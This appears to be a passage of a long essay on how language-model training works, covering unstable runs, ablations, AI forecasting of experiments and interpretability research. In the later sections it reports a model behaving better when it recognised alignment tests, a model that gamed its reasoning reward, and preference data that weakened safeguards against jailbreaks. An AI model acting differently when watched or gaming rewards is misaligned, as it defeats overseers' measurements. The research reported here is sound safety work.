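The loss also diverged several times, which was a learning problem. Around the same time, the engineers saw the numbers coming out of the network's last layer grow sharply and a safeguard called the loss scale collapse to zero. Half-precision arithmetic rounds anything much smaller than about 0.00000006 to zero, which would erase small gradients. The software therefore multiplies the loss by a large number, the loss scale, then calculates the gradients and divides them by the same number. If the results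 overflow, it lowers the loss scale and tries again, so a loss scale that falls to zero means the calculations keep overflowing.

When this happened, the engineers went back to a saved copy of the model from when the multiplier was still healthy, lowered the learning rate and carried on. Early in the run, they also lowered the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than the limit down to that length, so a gradient of length 3 would be cut to a tenth of its size instead of a third. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent didn't help, but installing a newer version of their training software reduced the growth in the last layer.

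These repairs saved the run, but they are good examples of the kludges that Creel describes. The engineers knew that three symptoms appeared together and that a lower learning rate usually made them go away. They did not establish which symptom came first, or why the loss diverged when it did. They had planned for the learning rate to rise for 2,000 steps and then fall steadily to a tenth of its peak over 300 billion tokens. Because they changed this schedule during training, a team that copied the original plan would not be copying the run that produced the model.

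At least one setting had a theoretical justification. The team divided the initial weights of certain output layers by $\sqrt{2L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers. This is the depth correction for unrelated contributions, and there are $2L$ of them because each transformer layer adds to the running total twice. In a model with 96 layers, the divisor is about 14. The team seems to have partly copied even this setting, since it drew on a published script for training a model of the same size.

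### Two hundred ablations

*DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent and much smoother run, which trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The team saw no serious spikes in the loss during the first stage of 6 trillion tokens, and never had to intervene or restart. They wanted pretraining to become an evidence-based discipline instead of "an intuition-led craft", and they published their data, logs, saved models and the results of more than 200 ablations.

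They took the network's architecture and tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, from Qwen2, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Several training settings match those in Meta's 2021 plan.

| | OPT-175B | daVinci-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 3 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 8 trillion |
| Optimiser | AdamW | AdamW |
| Adam's two averaging constants | 0.9 and 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.95 |
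| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Steps of warm-up | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Planned final learning rate | 10% of the peak | 10% of the peak |

The models differ nearly sixtyfold in size, so two teams searching independently would be very unlikely to find the same values. More likely, both took them from earlier recipes. The values may have survived because they work well, or because each team copied the previous team's and used its computation on other questions. Copying can keep a poor value in use, as Wen and colleagues found with the learning rate in a common recipe for AdamW.

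Qin and colleagues spent most of their experiments on data, where they had neither a theory nor a default to rely on. In two runs of 500 billion tokens each, they compared code filtered by simple rules with code that a language model had also screened for quality. With the extra screening, the average score across all their tests rose from 46.66 to 46.93. The score on one programming test rose by 3.4 points, while another fell slightly. They call the gains modest but consistent, though luck is hard to rule out because each version has only one score. The next experiment had a clearer result. When a language model rewrote web pages about mathematics into tidier explanations, the score on MATH, a test of competition problems, rose from 38 to 45, while the score on simpler word problems rose by only 1.4 points.

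They also tested mixtures on copies of the real model instead of on a small proxy. Starting from the version that had finished the first stage, they tried five combinations of code and science text, training on 500 billion tokens for each. A mixture with 30 per cent of each did better overall than one with 40 per cent code and 20 per cent science. These five tests alone used 2.5 trillion tokens, nearly a third as many as the finished model. Testing this way removes the need to assume that a result from a small model will hold for a larger one, but few teams could afford it for a model 50 times the size.

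Even after so many ablations, the team still adjusted the data mixture during training in response to the scores. Scores for general knowledge levelled off within the first trillion tokens. After 4 trillion, the team cut the share of ordinary web text from 68 to 55 per cent in favour of code and science, and scores in those subjects began to rise faster again. Qin and colleagues credit the new mixture, but they had begun lowering the learning rate at the same time, which often improves results by itself, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed. A further shift towards code and science, with the learning rate held constant, brought little improvement.

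They then compared adding text in the form of questions and answers with continuing to adjust the old mixture. Both versions started from the same saved model, and the one with questions and answers did much better on code and science, which is good evidence for the change. The MATH score rose from 22 at the end of the first stage to 62.8 at the end of training, but the size of that gain calls for some caution because the model had probably practised on questions much like those in the test. The largest part of the question data came from a method that generates solutions to seed problems drawn from existing benchmarks, including MATH.

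The team got its most surprising result when it varied the share of questions and answers from 10 to 100 per cent. Science scores kept rising, but code scores rose only until the share reached 30 per cent and then collapsed. The team chose 30 per cent. In the next phase it tried 30, 50 and 70 per cent, and this time larger shares gave better results even for code, with average scores of 47.2, 49.9 and 52.4.

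Qin and colleagues offer a plausible hypothesis for each result. About 80 per cent of the questions were about science, so the model may have seen the few coding questions too often. In the later phase, the earlier balanced training may have protected it. Repeating the experiment with many more coding questions would test the first hypothesis directly, by showing whether the collapse disappeared. The ablations were enough for the team to choose a mixture, but not to predict what would happen if the model were larger or the questions different.

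The choice of test can also change the result. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, OLMo-2 led Qwen-2.5 by 0.2 points when Qin and colleagues scored the two published models by the probability they gave to each answer. When the models had to write out their answers, Qwen-2.5 led by 2.9 points. A team deciding between two datasets could face the same reversal, and would need to know what the model was for before it could say which dataset was better.

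### Fewer surprises or more trials

The later run was calmer, but it differed too much from the earlier one to show that training became predictable between 2022 and 2026. The 2026 model was much smaller and used an architecture that another company had already trained successfully. It also used a newer number format, bfloat16, which covers about the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so training doesn't normally need the multiplier that kept collapsing in Meta's run. Engineers removed that failure by changing how processors store numbers, without having to explain why the network's outputs grew.

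The Marin group's accurate forecast of its final loss is better evidence of progress, since a team can't forecast that well if its training run keeps diverging. But the forecast depended on a fixed recipe, and new recipes can still make training unstable, as Khatri and colleagues found in late 2025 with some of their reinforcement learning designs.

The records suggest that builders can now often keep the loss under control when they stay close to a familiar design, but that they have improved much less at choosing data. For that task, Qin and colleagues replaced intuition with controlled comparisons, which is a gain because other people can check the results and avoid repeating failures. The work is still trial and error, with more trials than before, and the team found out that code scores could collapse only after its own experiments made them collapse.

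Two runs by different organisations are too few to establish a trend. A fair test would follow one team through several generations of models, record its predictions beforehand and count every run, including abandoned ones. Few builders publish that much. Qin and colleagues compared what developers disclose about five models and found that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 came without ablations, reasons for the data mixture or negative results. OLMo 3, from an openly documented research project, came with ablations but no negative results. The researchers gave their own model full marks, so their scoring is not neutral, but anyone can confirm that most companies don't explain how they chose their data.

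Companies that offer their models only through a paid service disclose even less, and they train many of the largest models. They may have methods that make training far more predictable than public records suggest, or they may restart runs as often as Meta did in 2021. Published reports also favor successes, because teams have little reason to write about the designs they abandoned before finding one that worked.

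## Choosing experiments, by human judgement and by AI systems

Published training reports don't show how often model builders choose the wrong idea, but researchers can find out by asking people to predict an experiment's result before they see it. The accuracy of these predictions is a fairly direct measure of how well people understand model building. Scaling laws have a narrower use, because they forecast how one recipe will behave at a larger size, not which of two untried ideas is better.

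### Retests of published improvements

Anyone who publishes an improvement is in effect predicting that it will help other people's models too. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* by testing many published changes to the transformer in one shared setting. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were either minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase used for the tests. Narang and colleagues suspect that the gains depended on implementation details.

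Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, summarise the earlier result as about five useful changes out of more than 40. They ran a similar experiment on 19 changes from 2020 to 2026, training models with 1.2 billion parameters on the same data with the same settings. They compared the models by their average score on 12 tests. To measure chance variation, they trained the unmodified model three times with different random seeds, and its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Six changes raised the average score by more than twice that amount, six lowered it by more than twice that amount, and seven made no clear difference.

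Some of the six successes could be luck. If none of the 19 changes did anything, and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking significant, at least one would still look significant 62 per cent of the time. After correcting for this, the team had two successes left. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Only Softpick, a one-line change that sets small attention weights to exactly zero, passed both checks.

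This count may be too strict. Seven promising changes completed training at the larger size, and all beat the unmodified model, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of the seven had shown no clear benefit at the smaller size. The team trained the larger unmodified model only once, so a poor result from that run could have made all seven look better than they were, but these gaps are several times the variation seen at the smaller size. Using the same settings for every change may also have hidden some benefits, since a new component can require changes to other settings, as Rahimi and Recht warned in 2017.

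It was hard to predict which changes would help most. The seven changes ranked very differently at the two model sizes, and the best at 3 billion parameters had ranked seventh at 1.2 billion. Loss was also a poor guide to test scores. One way of computing attention raised the loss by only 2.4 per cent but cut the average test score by 16 points.

### Experts against a fine-tuned model

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether anyone could pick the better of two research ideas in advance. Each pair of competing methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, came from a single conference paper that had compared them on at least three benchmarks. A judge read descriptions of the two methods without the results and predicted which would win on more benchmarks. The test set contained 1,585 pairs,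 each with at least one idea published after the cutoff date of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and combined it with a program that finds and summarises related papers. This system chose correctly 77 per cent of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, even when combined with the same program.

For 45 of the pairs, all about language models, Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers and assigned five to each of five topics. About two thirds had published on their topic. The groups' majority views were right for 22 pairs, or 48.9 per cent, slightly worse than chance. The system was right for 29, or 64.4 per cent. Wen and colleagues then identified the most accurate expert on each topic in hindsight, and these five were right for 27 pairs in total, or 60 per cent.

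The experts also had little shared judgement to draw on. Each agreed with the majority of their group about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent for five people tossing coins.

The test had only 45 pairs, so the system's true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 77 per cent, and it beat the best experts by only two pairs. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. People choosing experiments for their own project know the code and remember what failed recently, so the result may understate how well they choose.

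The scoring was stricter for models than for people. People judged each pair of ideas once, but models judged it twice, with the order reversed the second time, and were marked wrong if their two answers conflicted. This makes the system's win over the experts more impressive. It also makes the models without fine-tuning look worse than they were, because a model that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent instead of 50.

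A more serious problem is that the correct answer was whatever the paper had reported. Since inventors tend to tune their own method best, a system could do well just by recognising the inventors' method. Wen and colleagues ruled out some shortcuts. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead it to favour them. But they acknowledge that it may rely on other misleading cues.

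They therefore also tested the system on unpublished ideas from an earlier study, half from people and half from an AI system. Researchers in that study had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Each test paired a new idea with an existing baseline, and the system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6 per cent. The paper does not report how often the baseline won. If it won most of the time, always choosing the baseline could have done just as well.

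### Simple rules as rivals

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. The 8-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned chose correctly 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5.

Their breakdown of the test pairs allows a comparison with a much simpler rule, choosing the newer idea. When the two ideas came from different years, the newer one won about 72 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned model was right about 81 per cent of the time on the same pairs, although its input did not include the dates. For ideas from the same year, where the rule is no help, the model's accuracy fell to 65 per cent. The model therefore learned something beyond the rule, but the rule alone would have achieved much of its success.

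The model also had to do little forecasting, because its training pairs included other ideas from the same leaderboards and years. No version of the model exceeded 49 per cent on 705 pairs from fields other than language processing, though GPT-5 did no better. The best version reached 67.5 per cent on Wen and colleagues' test pairs.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models to predict a score instead of picking a winner. Language models first proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight small tasks, such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds, then implemented and ran them. They were told to improve the score with half of the changes, and for the other half to suggest something that sounded sensible but would make it worse. Five models then predicted each new score without being told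 which instruction had applied.

The most accurate model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of change correctly 82 per cent of the time. Its $R^2$ was 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Bansal and colleagues explain that if predictions and results both follow bell curves, and a model ranks many ideas, its top choice will on average improve on the average idea by $\sqrt{R^2}$ times as much as the best idea does. This fraction is 70 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 36 per cent for Kimi K3, the weakest model.

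They compared the models only with chance, but the proposers' instructions provide a harder comparison. The changes moved the score in the intended direction about 74 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra predicted the direction correctly for 76 per cent of them, hardly better than that, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse. (The intention is itself a forecast by a language model, so this baseline already contains some knowledge.)

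Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a score rose by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of about 1.2. But an uncertain forecaster should make predictions that are less extreme than the results, just as a sensible weather forecast rarely predicts record heat. A fairer check is how much the score changed for a given prediction. Dividing $R^2$ by the slope of the fitted line gives $0.49 / 0.61 \approx 0.8$. Each extra standard deviation that Opus 5.5 predicted therefore came with an actual change of only about 0.8, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too extreme.

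Some individual predictions were far off. When asked for a harmful change on the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed making one penalty on large weights ten times as strong. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. The researchers ran each change only once, so luck may explain part of such errors. All eight tasks were also far smaller than training a language model.

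### Forecasts from the start of a run

As well as reading an idea's description, experienced builders can start a run, watch the loss for a while and stop it if it looks bad. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can also judge a run from its early part, using 682 real training runs. The models were given the first 20 per cent of each run, with its settings, description and code, and predicted the rest of the curve.

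The simplest forecast is that the curve will stay where it is. Zhao, Li and colleagues scored every method against this:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{typical error of the forecast}}{\text{typical error of repeating the last value}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than repeating the last value scores 0. If repeating the last value misses by 0.50 and a forecast misses by 0.15, the forecast scores 0.70. The table compares the best language model with the best method that only fits a curve.

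| Kind of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, language models therefore did little better than a program given no information about the experiment. On 129 later runs, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees scored 0.76, slightly better than the best language models at 0.74. The language models had a clearer advantage on noisy reinforcement learning curves, where about a third of the best model's lead came from reading the description and code.

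None of the methods reliably predicted which runs would fail. When allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41 per cent of failures. It used only statistics of the curve, and language models given all the extra information did no better.

One experiment comes close to testing whether an AI system can identify what a design choice does. The researchers trained 72 small language models and froze the embedding layer in half of them partway through training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 received a description of the change and part of each training curve from before the freeze. They correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead at the end of the visible curve was right in only 46 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the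 actual increase of 0.116.

The perfect score is not very impressive, because all 36 pairs tested the same change and varied only in the learning rate, the random seed and how the learning rate fell at the end of training. Knowing that freezing this layer early does harm would be enough to get every pair right. When the two runs in a pair differed in the length of that final decline, Opus 5 was right in 73 per cent of 33 cases, compared with 45 per cent for choosing the leader.

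Forecasts of this quality can still save computation. Zhao, Li and colleagues replayed ten sets of pretraining runs and, in each set, continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. The chosen runs came very close to the best final loss. This took a third less computation on one group of runs, and 43 per cent less on the other, than getting equally close by continuing the runs that were leading at the time. The strategy did not help with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

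GPT-5.6 Sol's error in forecasting loss curves fell by 39 per cent when it could see the complete curves of three related runs. Letting the models write programs and search the literature made little difference to their forecasts and cost 2 to 18 times as much. The benefit of seeing related runs fits the accounts of the practitioners who said that they tune by hand to learn how their models behave, since they too are collecting examples of earlier results.

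### When AI systems run the trials

Language models can now carry out the whole cycle of trial and error, from proposing a change and editing the code to training the model, reading the score and deciding what to try next. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 88 per cent of the changes that Claude Fable 5.1 proposed to improve a score did so, compared with 62 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 52 per cent for Kimi K3. Each program had to finish within 15 minutes, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the models would choose experiments for a run that lasts months.

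Complete research projects have needed more help from people. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier system whose developers picked three of 256 candidate papers by hand, because language models were unreliable judges. Reviewers for a conference workshop accepted one of the three.

Automated trials could make theory easier to test. Suppose a theorist derives how the learning rate should change with width for a new kind of layer. Checking the rule at ten widths, with twenty learning rates each, takes 200 small runs and a lot of tedious programming. If an AI system does the programming overnight, the theorist can learn the next morning that the rule fails above a certain width and start looking for the reason. AI systems could also run the ablations that people skip when they are in a hurry. Simon and colleagues regard quick, cheap experiments as a main reason to expect a theory of training,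 and automation would make those experiments quicker.

The same systems could instead produce recipes that nobody can explain. Suppose an AI system tries 400 changes and keeps every one that passes a test, and a useless change has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If 20 of the changes help and all of them pass, about 19 of the 380 useless ones will pass as well. The new recipe then has about 39 changes, and nobody knows which ones make up the almost half that do nothing. These useless changes are Creel's kludges. They would accumulate faster than any human team could add them, and interactions between them would make a later failure very hard to trace.

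Which of these happens probably depends on what people ask the systems to achieve. Automatic scoring did not reward Donoho's contestants for understanding. Something similar happened when Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before choosing between two ideas. They based the reward on the choice and the format of the answer, and during training the model stopped giving reasons. When they penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before choosing. A laboratory that rewards its systems only for better scores should expect better scores but little explanation.

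### Foresight without reasons

A good enough predictor would let builders forecast results and run fewer trials, even if nobody understood how the predictor worked. That would meet two of the tests of declining opacity, but builders still couldn't explain why a change worked or trace a failure to its cause.

Getting the predictor to explain its answers has not helped much so far. Wen and colleagues reached 77 per cent accuracy when they trained their model on answers alone, but only about 48 per cent when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. They describe their predictor as a black box that people can use to rank ideas but not otherwise work with. Mule and colleagues trained a version that gave coherent reasons, but it was about six points less accurate. Another version's explanations sometimes called an idea more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. Even a coherent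 explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

An unexplained predictor is also hard to trust on a new kind of design. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested a program built to predict training results from numerical settings. It scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same set of experiments, but 0.28 when they left those runs out. A theory's assumptions would at least be explicit, so a builder could see that a new design breaks one. With an unexplained predictor, the builder may not learn that the predictions are unreliable until an expensive run goes wrong.

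Such a predictor could still help people understand training if they investigated its forecasts. A researcher could describe an experiment twice, changing one detail, and see whether the forecast changes. If it does, she can hypothesize that the detail matters and run the experiment to check. The predictor would help narrow the search, but training would become less opaque because of the experiments she chose and the explanation she found.

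Some people ask why anyone should work on a theory of training if AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful and will become more so. They also think it unlikely that an AI system working alone will suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expect the breakthroughs to come from scientists who work with AI. Finally, they argue that unless people are willing to let AI systems oversee themselves, keeping AI safe will require some human oversight, for which people need a theory they can understand.

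The reply about oversight is the most persuasive, but it gives people a reason to want such a theory without showing that they will get one. The prediction about collaboration is plausible, though Simon and colleagues offer little evidence for it. The prediction also leaves out the less dramatic possibility that AI systems keep improving recipes by trial and error without producing a theory that anyone, human or machine, understands. Sutton's examples of search overtaking human knowledge make that easy to imagine.

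The forecasting results give no sign that an AI system has a special view of its own training, though the phrase "understand itself" also suggests that it does. Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute what language models know about training to the public reports, logs and code the models learned from, which people can read too. Those sources contain the least information about failed runs and reinforcement learning runs, which the models also predict worst.

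## What interpretability research has given to model builders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the parts that produce it. Because they start from a finished network, their results apply first to the problem of explaining its predictions. The results matter to builders only if someone trains the next network differently because of them.

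### A network that adds by rotation

The best-understood case is a small transformer that adds numbers on a kind of clock. On an ordinary clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours. They trained the transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

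Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network computes. It turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. For a number $a$, the angle is $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network then adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ with a formula from school trigonometry, and a matching one for the sine:

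$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score, adding up the results for several frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the answers. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because $14 \times 8$ is 112, just short of a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, that answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

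People can see patterns that a network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network and its output. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing nearly everything else cut it by 70 per cent. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with simple formulas, the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

They then used the algorithm to study how the network had learned. At each stage of training, they measured how well it did on all pairs using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

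| Passes through the data | Loss using only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Ordinary loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | begins to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

At first the network memorised its examples. For the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built the rotation algorithm and came to depend on it, although its ordinary loss barely changed. The jump came only when training removed the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), those answers had been adding noise that interfered with the general algorithm.

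This explains the effect of weight decay, a training choice that favours the rotation algorithm because that algorithm works with smaller weights than memorising does. With weaker decay the jump came much later, and with no decay or other regularisation it never came. When the network had enough training data, the delay disappeared.

Nanda and colleagues could not have forecast the jump, because they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track. They also put a lot of manual work into one tiny network. Their measure works less well for subtraction in similar clock arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks trained to subtract also depend on frequencies outside the main ones.

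### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Nobody knows in advance which formulas to look for in a language model, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate these features.

Its input is the list of numbers $x$ that one layer of the language model produces while reading a piece of text. Suppose there are 4,000 of them. The autoencoder turns them into a much longer list $f$ of perhaps 64,000 feature strengths, almost all zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

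$$f = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + d, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $D$ is the direction that one feature adds to the layer's activity, and training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $d$. The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second part penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each piece of text with only a few features. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Because researchers don't have to specify the features in advance, the method can find ones they didn't expect.

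The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. If a feature's true strength is 1, the autoencoder minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $f$ is the estimated strength and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the estimate is 0.9. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this error in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the step that detects which features are active from the step that estimates their strength.

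An attribution graph shows how features produce a particular answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with sparse stand-ins whose features they can label. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then prune the weak links. If a model completes "The river through the capital of France is the" with "Seine", the graph might show features for France and capitals activating a feature for Paris, which raises the probability of "Seine".

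To check this, a researcher can replace the Paris feature in the original model with a London feature and see whether the answer changes to "Thames". Such tests are essential because the graph describes the stand-ins rather than the original model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that circuits found this way may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose.

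### Setbacks and a change of aim

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including ones that users had disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's numbers, fitted to labelled examples. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of disguise it had not been fitted to. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on new disguises. The team had expected them to do better, because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

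Other tests had also gone badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods matched autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how good results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong rival method. Later, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

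Smith and colleagues name several flaws in autoencoders. Weak activations of a feature often make no sense, and a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, so that an "animal" feature might not activate for elephants. For more, they refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which also lists how to apply the field's methods to particular goals as an open problem. The DeepMind team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

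Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment showed. Even a perfect list of a model's features, he argued, might not make a better detector than a probe. He expects interpretability to be most useful where no available data can separate an unwanted part of a model's reasoning from a wanted one. His example was a program that guesses people's professions from biographies. If gender and profession always go together in the training data, more training on that data cannot stop the program using gender, but someone who finds the gender features can switch them off. (Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on this task too, which Marks took as a sign that the task had been easier than he thought.)

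By the end of 2025, the DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead chose problems on which it could measure success, as Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic's alignment tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in these tests, partly because it had become better at recognising them. Researchers corrected this misleading measurement without understanding most of the model. They subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

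*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this approach, arguing that if interpretability always has to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, researchers will keep whatever wins and drop what produced understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post made a similar point, that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. This criticism is strong when the goal is to understand how training builds a model, since subtracting a direction can correct the model without anyone learning how training put that direction there. But the ambitious approach may also fail, because nobody will completely reverse-engineer a network if what it learns has no short description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect.

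Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for the ambitious approach in *The urgency of interpretability* (2025). He argued that researchers might eventually examine a model as thoroughly as a doctor examines a patient with an MRI scan, but that models were improving faster than the methods for studying them. He set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

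*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for finding what a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The model can report these contents, hold them deliberately and use them for intermediate steps of reasoning that it doesn't write down, while much of its other processing happens outside them. This structure resembles one described by a theory of human consciousness, and two of the neuroscientists who developed that theory commented on the paper in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The result is good evidence that researchers can still discover large-scale structure inside language models. To use this result, builders would next have to find out which data or design choices strengthen or weaken that structure.

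### Checking preference data

Some interpretability researchers have begun to use internal features before and during training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to find what distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones in preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Their analysis of Dolci, a widely used public collection, drew their attention to side effects of training on it, such as weaker safeguards. A model was easier to trick into giving harmful answers after preference training on Dolci than before.

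Their methods for preventing such effects rest on a standard result. If a model starts with probabilities $\pi_0$ and training rewards answer $y$ to prompt $x$ by $r$, while charging for every departure from the original model, the best final probabilities are

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but people preferred the flattering one, so its reward is 0.5 higher. With $\beta = 0.25$, training makes it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If the builder can measure flattery from an internal feature and subtracts 0.5 from that answer's reward, the two stay equally likely.

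Activation steering does something similar inside the network. Chen and colleagues used it in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are internal directions for traits such as flattery. The builder adds the direction during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait, and removes it afterwards.

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to keep a model from learning unwanted traits. For the test, they rewrote 5 per cent of the training examples to teach a model with 8 billion parameters traits such as overconfidence. The methods were subtracting a feature's score from the reward, steering, filtering out telltale words, and asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training. The last method needs no access to the network. The model can associate the trait with the request, which the builder later leaves out.

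All four methods substantially reduced the traits, but filtering was less reliable for diffuse ones. The prompt was among the more consistent methods, so this experiment gives builders little reason to prefer an internal method for removing a trait they have already identified. Internal features may still help them notice the trait. Smith and colleagues also used autoencoder features to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They thought they could probably have found this without autoencoders, given more time.

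### Rewards from inside the model

A model's internal features can also replace an expensive judge during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to make fewer false claims. Checking a claim properly required a stronger language model with web search, so they trained probes on Gemma's internal activity to imitate that judge's verdicts. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims as Gemma wrote. Gemma then kept, retracted or corrected each flagged claim, and another set of probes scored the retractions and corrections to provide the training reward.

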